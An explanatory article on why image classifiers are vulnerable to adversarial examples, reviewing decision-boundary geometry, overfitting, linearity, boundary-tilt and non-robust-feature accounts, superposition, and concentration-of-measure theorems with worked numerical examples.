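# Adversarial Examples and the Geometry of Decision Boundaries: The Small-Hamming-Distance Explanation

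## Classifiers, decision boundaries and ways to measure a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a photograph that the neural network Inception v3 labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change too faint for a person to notice, the same network labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Nearly all neural networks trained in the ordinary way have this weakness, and more than a decade of work on defences has reduced it but not removed it.

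Researchers disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. Some early researchers suspected overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning what they have in common. Other explanations are geometric. An image classifier divides a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions among a limited number of labels, and perhaps any such division leaves every image close to a region with the wrong label. The 2019 paper offers a geometric explanation and makes the unusually definite prediction that changing about as many input values as there are classes should be enough to change the label.

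### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each consists of 784 brightness values. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each value is a coordinate, and the image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A colour image has three coordinates per pixel, for red, green and blue. The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", measure 32 by 32 pixels and have 3,072 coordinates. A photograph from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, has 150,528 coordinates at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. The letter n stands for the number of coordinates.

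A classifier turns these n numbers into m scores, called logits, one for each class, and assigns the label of the class with the largest score. Many networks then apply softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. If there are two classes and the scores are linear functions of the input, the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. A correctly labelled image and an adversarial example made from it lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. How easily an attacker can fool a classifier therefore depends on how far the boundary is from the original image, and in which directions.

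### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when its output is zero.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units, which output h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). From these outputs it computes two class scores, A = h₁ + h₂ and B = 2h₂ + 0.2. The first unit switches between zero and positive output at the line x₁ = x₂, and the second at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines cut the plane into four cells. Neither unit switches within a cell, so both scores are linear in the inputs there.

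| Units on | Score A | Score B | Local matrix (row for A; row for B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.8 | (2, 0); (2, 2) |
| First only | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | (1, −1); (0, 0) |
| Second only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.8 | (1, 1); (2, 2) |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | (0, 0); (0, 0) |

The local matrix contains the multipliers of x₁ and x₂, which are the rates at which each score changes as x₁ or x₂ changes. When an input crosses from the cell where both units are on to the cell where only the first is on, the second unit's contribution disappears and all four entries of the matrix change. The scores do not jump, because a ReLU's output is zero at the point where it switches. A continuous function like this one, which is linear plus a constant within each region, is called piecewise linear.

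The decision boundary of the little network is where A equals B. With only the first unit on, it is the sloping line x₁ − x₂ = 0.2. With both on, it is the level line x₂ = 0.4. The two lines meet at (0.6, 0.4), where the second unit switches. With the first unit off, B is always higher. The boundary is therefore flat inside a cell and can bend where it passes into the next one. It is distinct from the edges of the cells. At the point (0.7, 0.35), the scores are A = 0.4 and B = 0.3. Raising x₂ by 0.1 leaves A unchanged and lifts B to 0.5, so the label flips from A to B.

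The same method works for networks of any depth. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) represent each layer's on/off pattern as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, then multiply these matrices with the weight matrices, layer by layer, to get the local matrix T. For a change δ small enough to stay inside the cell, the class scores change by exactly Tδ. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, are a special case.

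The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. In an example from Huchette and colleagues, a network with one input and four units per layer produces a zigzag with 4 pieces when it has one layer, 16 when it has two and 4ᴸ when it has L. In the input space, a later unit's switching line also bends where it crosses an earlier unit's. Different cells can share the same linear function. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) describe a network with two inputs and six units that has seven on/off patterns but only three different linear functions.

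### Three ways to measure a change

Suppose an image has five coordinates and an attacker adds the vector (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0) to it. The Hamming distance, also written L0, is the number of coordinates that differ, which here is 2. The Euclidean distance, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which here is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The maximum change, L-infinity, is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate, which here is 0.4.

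The three measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders, as some larger cases show.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Hamming | Euclidean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eleven coordinates go from 0 to 1 | 11 | 3.3 | 1 |
| All 3,072 coordinates move by 0.01 | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Hamming distance counts a changed coordinate once, whether it moves by a thousandth or across its whole range, so a Hamming limit lets an attacker make a few changes as large as the format allows. Euclidean distance squares each difference, so large changes add disproportionately to the total. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, an attacker could move one coordinate through half its range, or move all 3,072 by about 0.009 each, a little over two of the 255 steps of brightness. A shift of two steps everywhere is much harder to see than a few isolated bright dots.

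Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three distances and stressed that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. On MNIST, their Hamming attacks left visible marks, but almost none of their Euclidean attacks did. In colour images, they count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, whereas an earlier Hamming attack counted each colour value separately. Changing a given number of pixels can therefore mean changing up to three times as many coordinates.

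### The discovery of 2013

Two groups described the weakness in 2013, starting from different problems. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying what image networks learn (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). Given an image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the closest image, in Euclidean distance, that the network would give that label. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and a penalty that shrinks as the network's output approaches the chosen label. With changes that were hard to see, they made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label a range of photographs "ostrich". Much larger random noise caused fewer errors, so the direction of a change matters more than its size. They found such "blind spots" close to almost every test image they tried, and separately trained networks also misclassified many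 of the altered images.

The other group came from computer security, where people have long disguised spam and malicious software to get past filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, started with a malicious file and used the gradient of the detector's score to lower that score until the detector classified the file as harmless. Their detectors judged PDF files by how often certain keywords occurred, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a single flat boundary. In a demonstration on MNIST, they made the same kind of classifier mistake a "3" for a "7", although the altered digit only weakly resembled a seven.

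Neural networks at first seemed much more robust in the PDF tests because their score is almost flat far from the boundary, which left gradient descent with almost no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often. An attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the classifier is robust, which has complicated the measurement of robustness ever since.

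### Kinds of attack and robust accuracy

An attack is targeted if it must produce one chosen wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Security researchers sometimes call these "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks respectively, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) does. Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack to make a network label images as ostriches. In a task with two classes, such as harmless and malicious, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label. An untargeted attack is never harder than a targeted one, since an attacker could try every wrong label and keep whichever needs the smallest change.

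Researchers compare classifiers by their robust accuracy, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define as the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within a stated limit. Computing this share exactly is infeasible for large networks. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. In practice, researchers report the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may cause errors on some of the remaining inputs. The public RobustBench leaderboard uses four fixed attacks in sequence, running each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous ones. For CIFAR-10, its limits are a maximum change of 8/255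 or a Euclidean distance of 0.5. It has no track for Hamming distance, so a high rank is not direct evidence that a classifier resists a few large changes.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models from this leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of a thousand test images, the attacks therefore make it mislabel about 183 that it had labelled correctly. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

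### Every class seems to be nearby

One nearby boundary would explain an untargeted attack, but a small targeted change requires the region of the chosen class to be nearby too. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner succeeded for every image they tried, with an average Euclidean change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class and 0.51 to reach the hardest of the nine. On Inception v3, which has a thousand classes, they sampled a hundred wrong labels for each image, and the hardest of these required an average change of 2.22. That is roughly one brightness level per coordinate if spread evenly over the network's 268,203 input coordinates.

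Nearly every image a classifier receives appears to lie close to all the other classes at once, which ordinary spatial intuition does little to explain. On a map of ten countries, most towns are near two or three borders at most. A town could be close to the other nine countries only if it stood near a point where all ten meet, and hardly any town can be there. Shamir and colleagues write that the classes look intertwined "in a fractal-like way", with any point in any class close to the boundaries with all the others. They add that most earlier explanations dealt with untargeted attacks and so didn't address this closeness to every class. In *A Simple Explanation for the Mysterious Existence of Adversarial Examples*, the summary of a talk at MIT, Shamir also noted that nobody could say which properties of a network determine how many coordinates an attacker has to change.

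## Overfitting and boundary shape as rival explanations

An overfitted network has memorised chance details of its training images, so it usually has a low error on those images and a noticeably higher one on test images. If overfitting caused adversarial examples, networks that start from different random weights or train on different images would memorise different details, and an image that fools one network should seldom fool another. Adversarial examples should also become less common with more training data or with regularisation, which covers penalties and other methods that stop a network from fitting its training images too closely.

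### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples differ from one training run to the next. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half, then trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had larger layers. For each network, they altered the test images just enough to make it misclassify them all, then tested the other two on the altered images. The sizes in the table are root-mean-square changes per pixel, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

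| Change to the test images | Size | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Smallest that fools C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| The same, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks misclassify about 2% of unaltered test images. Compared with that baseline, the smallest changes that fool A raise C's error rate only slightly, so to that extent adversarial examples do differ between training runs. The direction of the changes carries over much better. When A's changes were enlarged to 0.1, C misclassified 43% of the images, although the two networks had trained on separate sets of images. They cannot have memorised the same chance patterns from separate sets, so they must have learned something that both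 sets contain.

Networks often agree on the wrong label too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial examples for a deep MNIST network and gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, they would agree about 11% of the time. The researchers also trained twelve networks from different random starts and combined them, which should cancel the quirks of any single run. Adversarial examples made for one member still fooled the combination on 87.9% of test images. However, these examples changed every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, and large changes transfer more easily than small ones.

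### Regularisation and more data

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a standard form of regularisation. When Szegedy and colleagues made it ten thousand times stronger in a linear MNIST classifier, the average change that fooled the classifier grew from 0.062 to 0.14. But the classifier also became much less accurate, with test error rising from 7.4% to 20%.

The version with the weakest penalty misclassified 6.7% of its training images and 7.4% of the test images, so it had barely overfitted. Changes of 0.062 were still enough to make it misclassify images, and changes of about the same size (0.058 and 0.065) were enough for two networks with hidden layers that fitted every training image. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage overfitting, gave no significant protection.

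The evidence about more data is less direct. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, learned from about 400 million captioned images, and attackers can still fool it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted images until CLIP matched them strongly with the words "a photo of a cat". At the size of CIFAR-10 images, the results varied in about 2,650 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real cat photographs vary appreciably in only about ten. The figure for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was about 3,060, so despite its vast training set, CLIP was still much closer to that classifier than to real photographs on this measure. However, CLIP also differs in design and training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

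### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas an overfitted network is too flexible. If an attacker may move each coordinate by at most ε, the best attack on a linear score moves every coordinate by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates.

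With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the score rises by about 3.1. If the attacker instead moved each coordinate up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.06. This explains why networks can tolerate a lot of noise and still misclassify an image after a small change in the right direction.

ReLU networks are linear within each cell, and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that they might be close to linear over longer distances too, which later work proved for some networks with random weights. Goodfellow's group tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes the gradient of the training loss once and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A single step like this should often fail if the network's output curves sharply. With ε = 0.25, it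 made a deep MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. When the researchers moved further in the same direction, the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. This is evidence against an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing because the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of coordinates, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to that score. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to separate threes from sevens at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits required a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images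 and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is random noise on the left half and either all black or all white on the right. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by visibly lightening a black right half or darkening a white one. Linearity lets many small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would give weight to things people cannot see.

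### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise from the angle of the decision boundary. Natural images occupy a thin part of the input space. The boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but the images only weakly constrain the angle at which it crosses that part.

Two training points, (1, 0.01) in one class and (−1, −0.01) in the other, differ almost entirely in their first coordinate. A vertical boundary, with weights (1, 0), lies at a distance of 1 from each. Weights of (1, 1000) also separate the points perfectly, with scores of 1 + 10 = 11 and −11. The distance from a point to a flat boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, here √(1² + 1000²) ≈ 1,000, so each point is only about 0.011 from this boundary. An attacker can flip the first point's label by lowering its second coordinate from 0.01 to −0.002,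 which reduces its score to −1. New points that resemble the original two still get the right labels, so a test set would not reveal the weakness.

Tanay and Griffin calculated that the effect also occurs in a less tidy example, normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary towards the thin direction, from 9 degrees to 81, changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

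Although their account is geometric, Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to a kind of overfitting. They measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In the black-and-white task, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised linear classifier misclassified some of these images and had a tilt of 3 degrees. When they forced the classifier to fit every training image, it used directions in which the data barely vary, and the tilt rose to 87 degrees. On real threes and sevens, weakening the regularisation step by step raised the tilt from 4 degrees to 83. At the weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error increased. They therefore suspected that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same overfitting.

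One of their own results doesn't fit this diagnosis well. When they rescaled every pixel to have equal variance before training, a common step, the regularisation that gave the best test accuracy also produced a tilt of about 86 degrees. The classifier misclassified only 1.2% of test digits, slightly fewer than without rescaling. A strongly tilted boundary can therefore accompany better performance on new images, which is hard to call overfitting in the usual sense.

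The idea has also been used to explain adversarial training, a defence in which an attack repeatedly alters the training images while their correct labels stay the same. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that this defence works by removing the tilt.

### Learning from wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network's weak spots are mere accidents from which nothing useful can be learned. They define a feature as any function of the image and call it useful if its value correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation with a small change to the image. The second coordinate in the example above is useful but non-robust, because its sign identifies the class perfectly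 and a shift of 0.02 gives a point the value typical of the other class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" starts with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For every training image, the paper picks a target class, alters the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class, and relabels it as that class. An image that plainly shows a dog might now be labeled "cat". The paper then trains a new network on these images alone and tests it on normal images with correct labels. It repeats the procedure on a reduced version of ImageNet.

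| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal reduced-ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The figures for the fixed targets are the most telling. If every altered dog carries the label "cat", a network that learned from what people see would call test dogs cats, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The fresh network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned holds for photographs that nobody has altered. (Shamir later offered a geometric reading of the same result.)

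Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separate networks are likely to find the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that the data matter as well as the training method. This robustness is limited to small changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a maximum change of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial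 training.

### Adversarial examples that are plain errors

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained one CIFAR-10 network as the target and ten more of the same design, then searched for changes that fooled the target while the other ten kept the correct label. The search succeeded for 98.6% of images at a maximum change of 8/255. Only 0.8% of these attacks worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of ordinary ones. Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-labels experiment with these images. The new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, so it scored 2.5% on normal test images, compared with 23.7% when trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

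Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can make a network fragile. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with pixel values around −1 and 1, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every coordinate. When a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could make it misclassify almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The network could fit the wrong labels, like the noise images in Tanay and Griffin's experiment, only by bringing the boundary close to the correctly labelled images.

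In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that overfitting to a limited sample can produce them. They claimed that fixing such errors would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain.

Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind is. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how far each altered image shifted the combined output of four other networks, identical except for their random starting weights. If the shift was very small, the error was specific to the attacked network. Such errors made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small. Above a certain size, most attacks exploited features the networks shared. This agrees with the 2013 MNIST results, in which the smallest changes transferred poorly but transferred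 well once enlarged.

Adversarial examples specific to one network are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues generated a set of them with Nakkiran's method and applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. The attacked network then classified 85.7% of these images correctly, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

### Features that share directions

A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature corresponds to a direction and the directions are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, and it causes interference between features. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an inner product of 0.1 with the directions of fifty other features. An attacker who raises each of the fifty by 0.2 raises the reading for "cat" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1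 = 1, without adding anything catlike to the image. Natural images activate few features at once, so the interference normally stays small.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They studied small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network. They also had to infer superposition from how accurately a second model, a sparse autoencoder, could reconstruct the network's internal activity.

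Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim less but give more detailed evidence. In their synthetic models, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. When the layer was narrower, adversarial examples appeared, and they transferred better between models that had arranged their features more similarly. Strong correlations in the training data forced nearly identical arrangements and raised transfer from 5% to 98%. Shared data can therefore make separately trained networks fail in the same way, even if the networks have no accidents of training in common.

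In image classifiers the effect depends heavily on compression. Stevinson and colleagues used the arrangement of class directions to predict how an attack on a CIFAR-10 network would shift the scores of classes other than its source and target. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Heavier weight decay also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, because it confined the network's activity to fewer dimensions. Regularisation might therefore make this weakness worse, which is the opposite of what the overfitting explanation predicts. However, the correlation describes the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

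*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work with non-robust features. In a small model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features. The strong features were thirty times larger by design, which makes the result less surprising. Nobody has yet shown the same selection in a full-sized network.

### What survives of the overfitting explanation

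Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for poor robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes whose points form round clouds in n dimensions. For clouds of a suitable width, a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn one that also withstands small changes to every coordinate grows roughly as √n. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that adversarial training overfits. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, while on test images it peaks and then declines.

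One of the two claims that "overfitting" covers is that adversarial examples come from accidental patterns that a classifier memorised from its training data and that don't help with new images. This is wrong as a general explanation, because classifiers that have hardly overfitted are also vulnerable, and a network can learn to classify normal photographs from adversarial changes alone. Memorised accidental patterns do account for some adversarial examples, particularly those that need the smallest changes.

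The other claim is that training leaves the boundary poorly constrained in directions where natural images barely vary. This claim holds up, and ordinary test accuracy barely tests it, because test images vary as little in those directions as training images do. Training on more photographs of the same kind would not necessarily constrain the boundary better. Overfitting in this sense is compatible with a geometric explanation, because it concerns where the boundary runs outside the region that natural images occupy.

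## Theorems that hold for every classifier on high-dimensional inputs

Any way of dividing a high-dimensional space might put the boundary close to natural images, in which case training would have little to do with it. In 2018 several groups proved theorems of roughly this form. The theorems hold for every classifier, but they rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs that photographs may not satisfy.

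### Concentration of measure

If each pixel of a 784-pixel image is made black or white by a fair coin toss, the number of white pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. A classifier that labels an image "bright" if at least 392 pixels are white and "dark" otherwise splits the possible images about equally. Yet changing at most 42 pixels, about 5% of the total, is enough to make 99.9% of all images bright. The standard deviation grows only as the square root of the number of pixels, so for an image with a hundred times as many pixels, changing about 0.5% of them is enough.

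In a space of many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not tiny. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds whatever the region's shape, because isoperimetric inequalities set a minimum on how much of the space lies within a given distance of a region, and this minimum depends only on the region's size.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly, in which a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move only along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting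 point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem assumes that the points are uniformly distributed over the sphere and that the classifier misclassifies some share of them. The average distance from a point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. Even then, it is only about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the same share of a normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the distance only to about 0.23. Networks of three designs came close to this limit.

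The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors at all. One of the three designs, whose units square their inputs, reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range a perfect solution requires, and it still had adversarial examples.

The limit does not carry over to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST images and is an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the images. For a convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of images, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors about five times as far away as that network's.

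### From spheres to images

Images with brightness values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved similar results for the cube under two assumptions. The classifier must assign the class in question to at most half of the cube, and the density of that class's images must have an upper limit U, which is 1 when the images are spread evenly over the cube.

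Their theorem on sparse changes applies to a random image from the class. With probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n), the classifier either already misclassifies the image or can be made to do so by changing at most k coordinates without leaving the cube. For n = 784 and U = 1, changing 65 coordinates is enough for 99% of images. The corresponding limit on Euclidean distance does not depend on n. With U = 1, a change of about 0.71 is enough for 99% of images, while the diagonal of the cube has length √n, which is 28 for MNIST.

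Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalised the argument to any space in which measure concentrates. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input, so a change that turns a cat into a dog does not count if the classifier then answers "dog". For Hamming distance, they assume that the coordinates are independent and that the classifier has a nonzero error rate. If this rate is 1% and n = 784, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of starting points by changing at most 85 coordinates. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that attackers can find such changes in polynomial time, so computational difficulty offers no general protection.

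### The square-root bound on changed pixels

A bound on the average number of changes has a short proof using McDiarmid's inequality. The inequality applies to a quantity D that depends on n independent coordinates and changes by at most 1 when any one of them changes. If D has mean M, the probability that D is at most M − t is no greater than exp(−2t²/n), and neither is the probability that D is at least M + t.

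Let R be the region that a classifier assigns to some class, and let a be the fraction of the cube that R fills. Pick a point at random, and let D be the smallest number of coordinates that must change to bring it into R. Changing one coordinate of the point alters D by at most 1, so the inequality applies. D is zero exactly when the point is already in R, which has probability a. Setting t = M gives

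a ≤ exp(−2M²/n), and therefore M ≤ √(n·ln(1/a)/2).

For n = 784 and a = 0.1, the mean distance is at most √(392 × 2.303), or about 30 pixels. By the other half of the inequality, the probability of needing 42.5 pixels more than the mean is at most exp(−2 × 42.5²/784), or about 1%. Changing 73 pixels is therefore enough for 99% of points.

| Number of coordinates | Fraction of the cube in the class | Mean changes, at most | Enough for 99% of points |
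|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 10% | 30 | 73 |
| 784 | One millionth | 74 | 117 |
| 784 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 300 | 343 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 59 | 144 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.1% | 721 | 1,310 |

The fractions in the table are illustrations, not measurements of real networks. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this derivation to bound how many training examples an attacker would have to replace to spoil a learning algorithm. The derivation works the same way for training examples as for pixels, because it assumes only that they are independent.

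### Reaching a chosen class

Shamir and colleagues object that concentration arguments explain only untargeted attacks. They picture each class as a blob with most of its points near the edge, where a point probably has only one other blob next to it.

The derivation above does not have this limitation, because R can be whichever class the attacker wants. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the 784-dimensional cube, at most 1% of points need more than 73 changes to reach a given class, so at least 90% of points are within 73 changes of all ten. With 83 changes, the figure rises to 99%. On a map of ten countries, by contrast, most points are typically far from at least one country.

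Shamir and colleagues also object that such arguments require large classes, which is partly right. The bound on distance depends on class size only through the square root of a logarithm, so even a class that fills a millionth of the cube is fairly close to most points. But much smaller classes can be far away. A class that covers only half of each coordinate's range fills 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻²³⁶. A random point has about half of its 784 coordinates outside that range, so reaching the class takes 392 changes on average.

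Whether real networks' classes are large enough is an empirical question. Salvatore and colleagues found that the class regions of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network extend in nearly all 3,072 dimensions, but this does not show how much volume they have, since the small cube in the last example also extends in every dimension. Shamir and colleagues' prediction does not depend on class size, although it allows pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.

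### Natural images are not random points

All these theorems permit exceptions, and every natural image could be one. A random point in the cube looks like television static. If 99% of the cube is within 73 changes of some class, the remaining 1% could still contain every photograph anyone will ever take. Shamir and colleagues point out that the natural examples of a class might lie in the middle of its region, far from any boundary, in which case the theorems would not explain why attackers can so easily change how those examples are classified.

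For example, with the classifier that labels images "bright" or "dark", almost every random image can be labeled "bright" after changing at most 42 pixels, but a handwritten digit with 100 white pixels on a black background requires 292 changes.

Shafahi and colleagues allow for uneven data through the density limit U, but their guarantee weakens quickly as U grows. If a class's images are spread evenly over a cube that covers half of each pixel's range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker may change at least 654 of the 784 pixels. If the cube covers only a third of each range, the theorem guarantees nothing even when the attacker may change every pixel. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so U is probably enormous. If the images lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little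 random noise to every image, which gives the surface some thickness and makes U finite, though not necessarily small.

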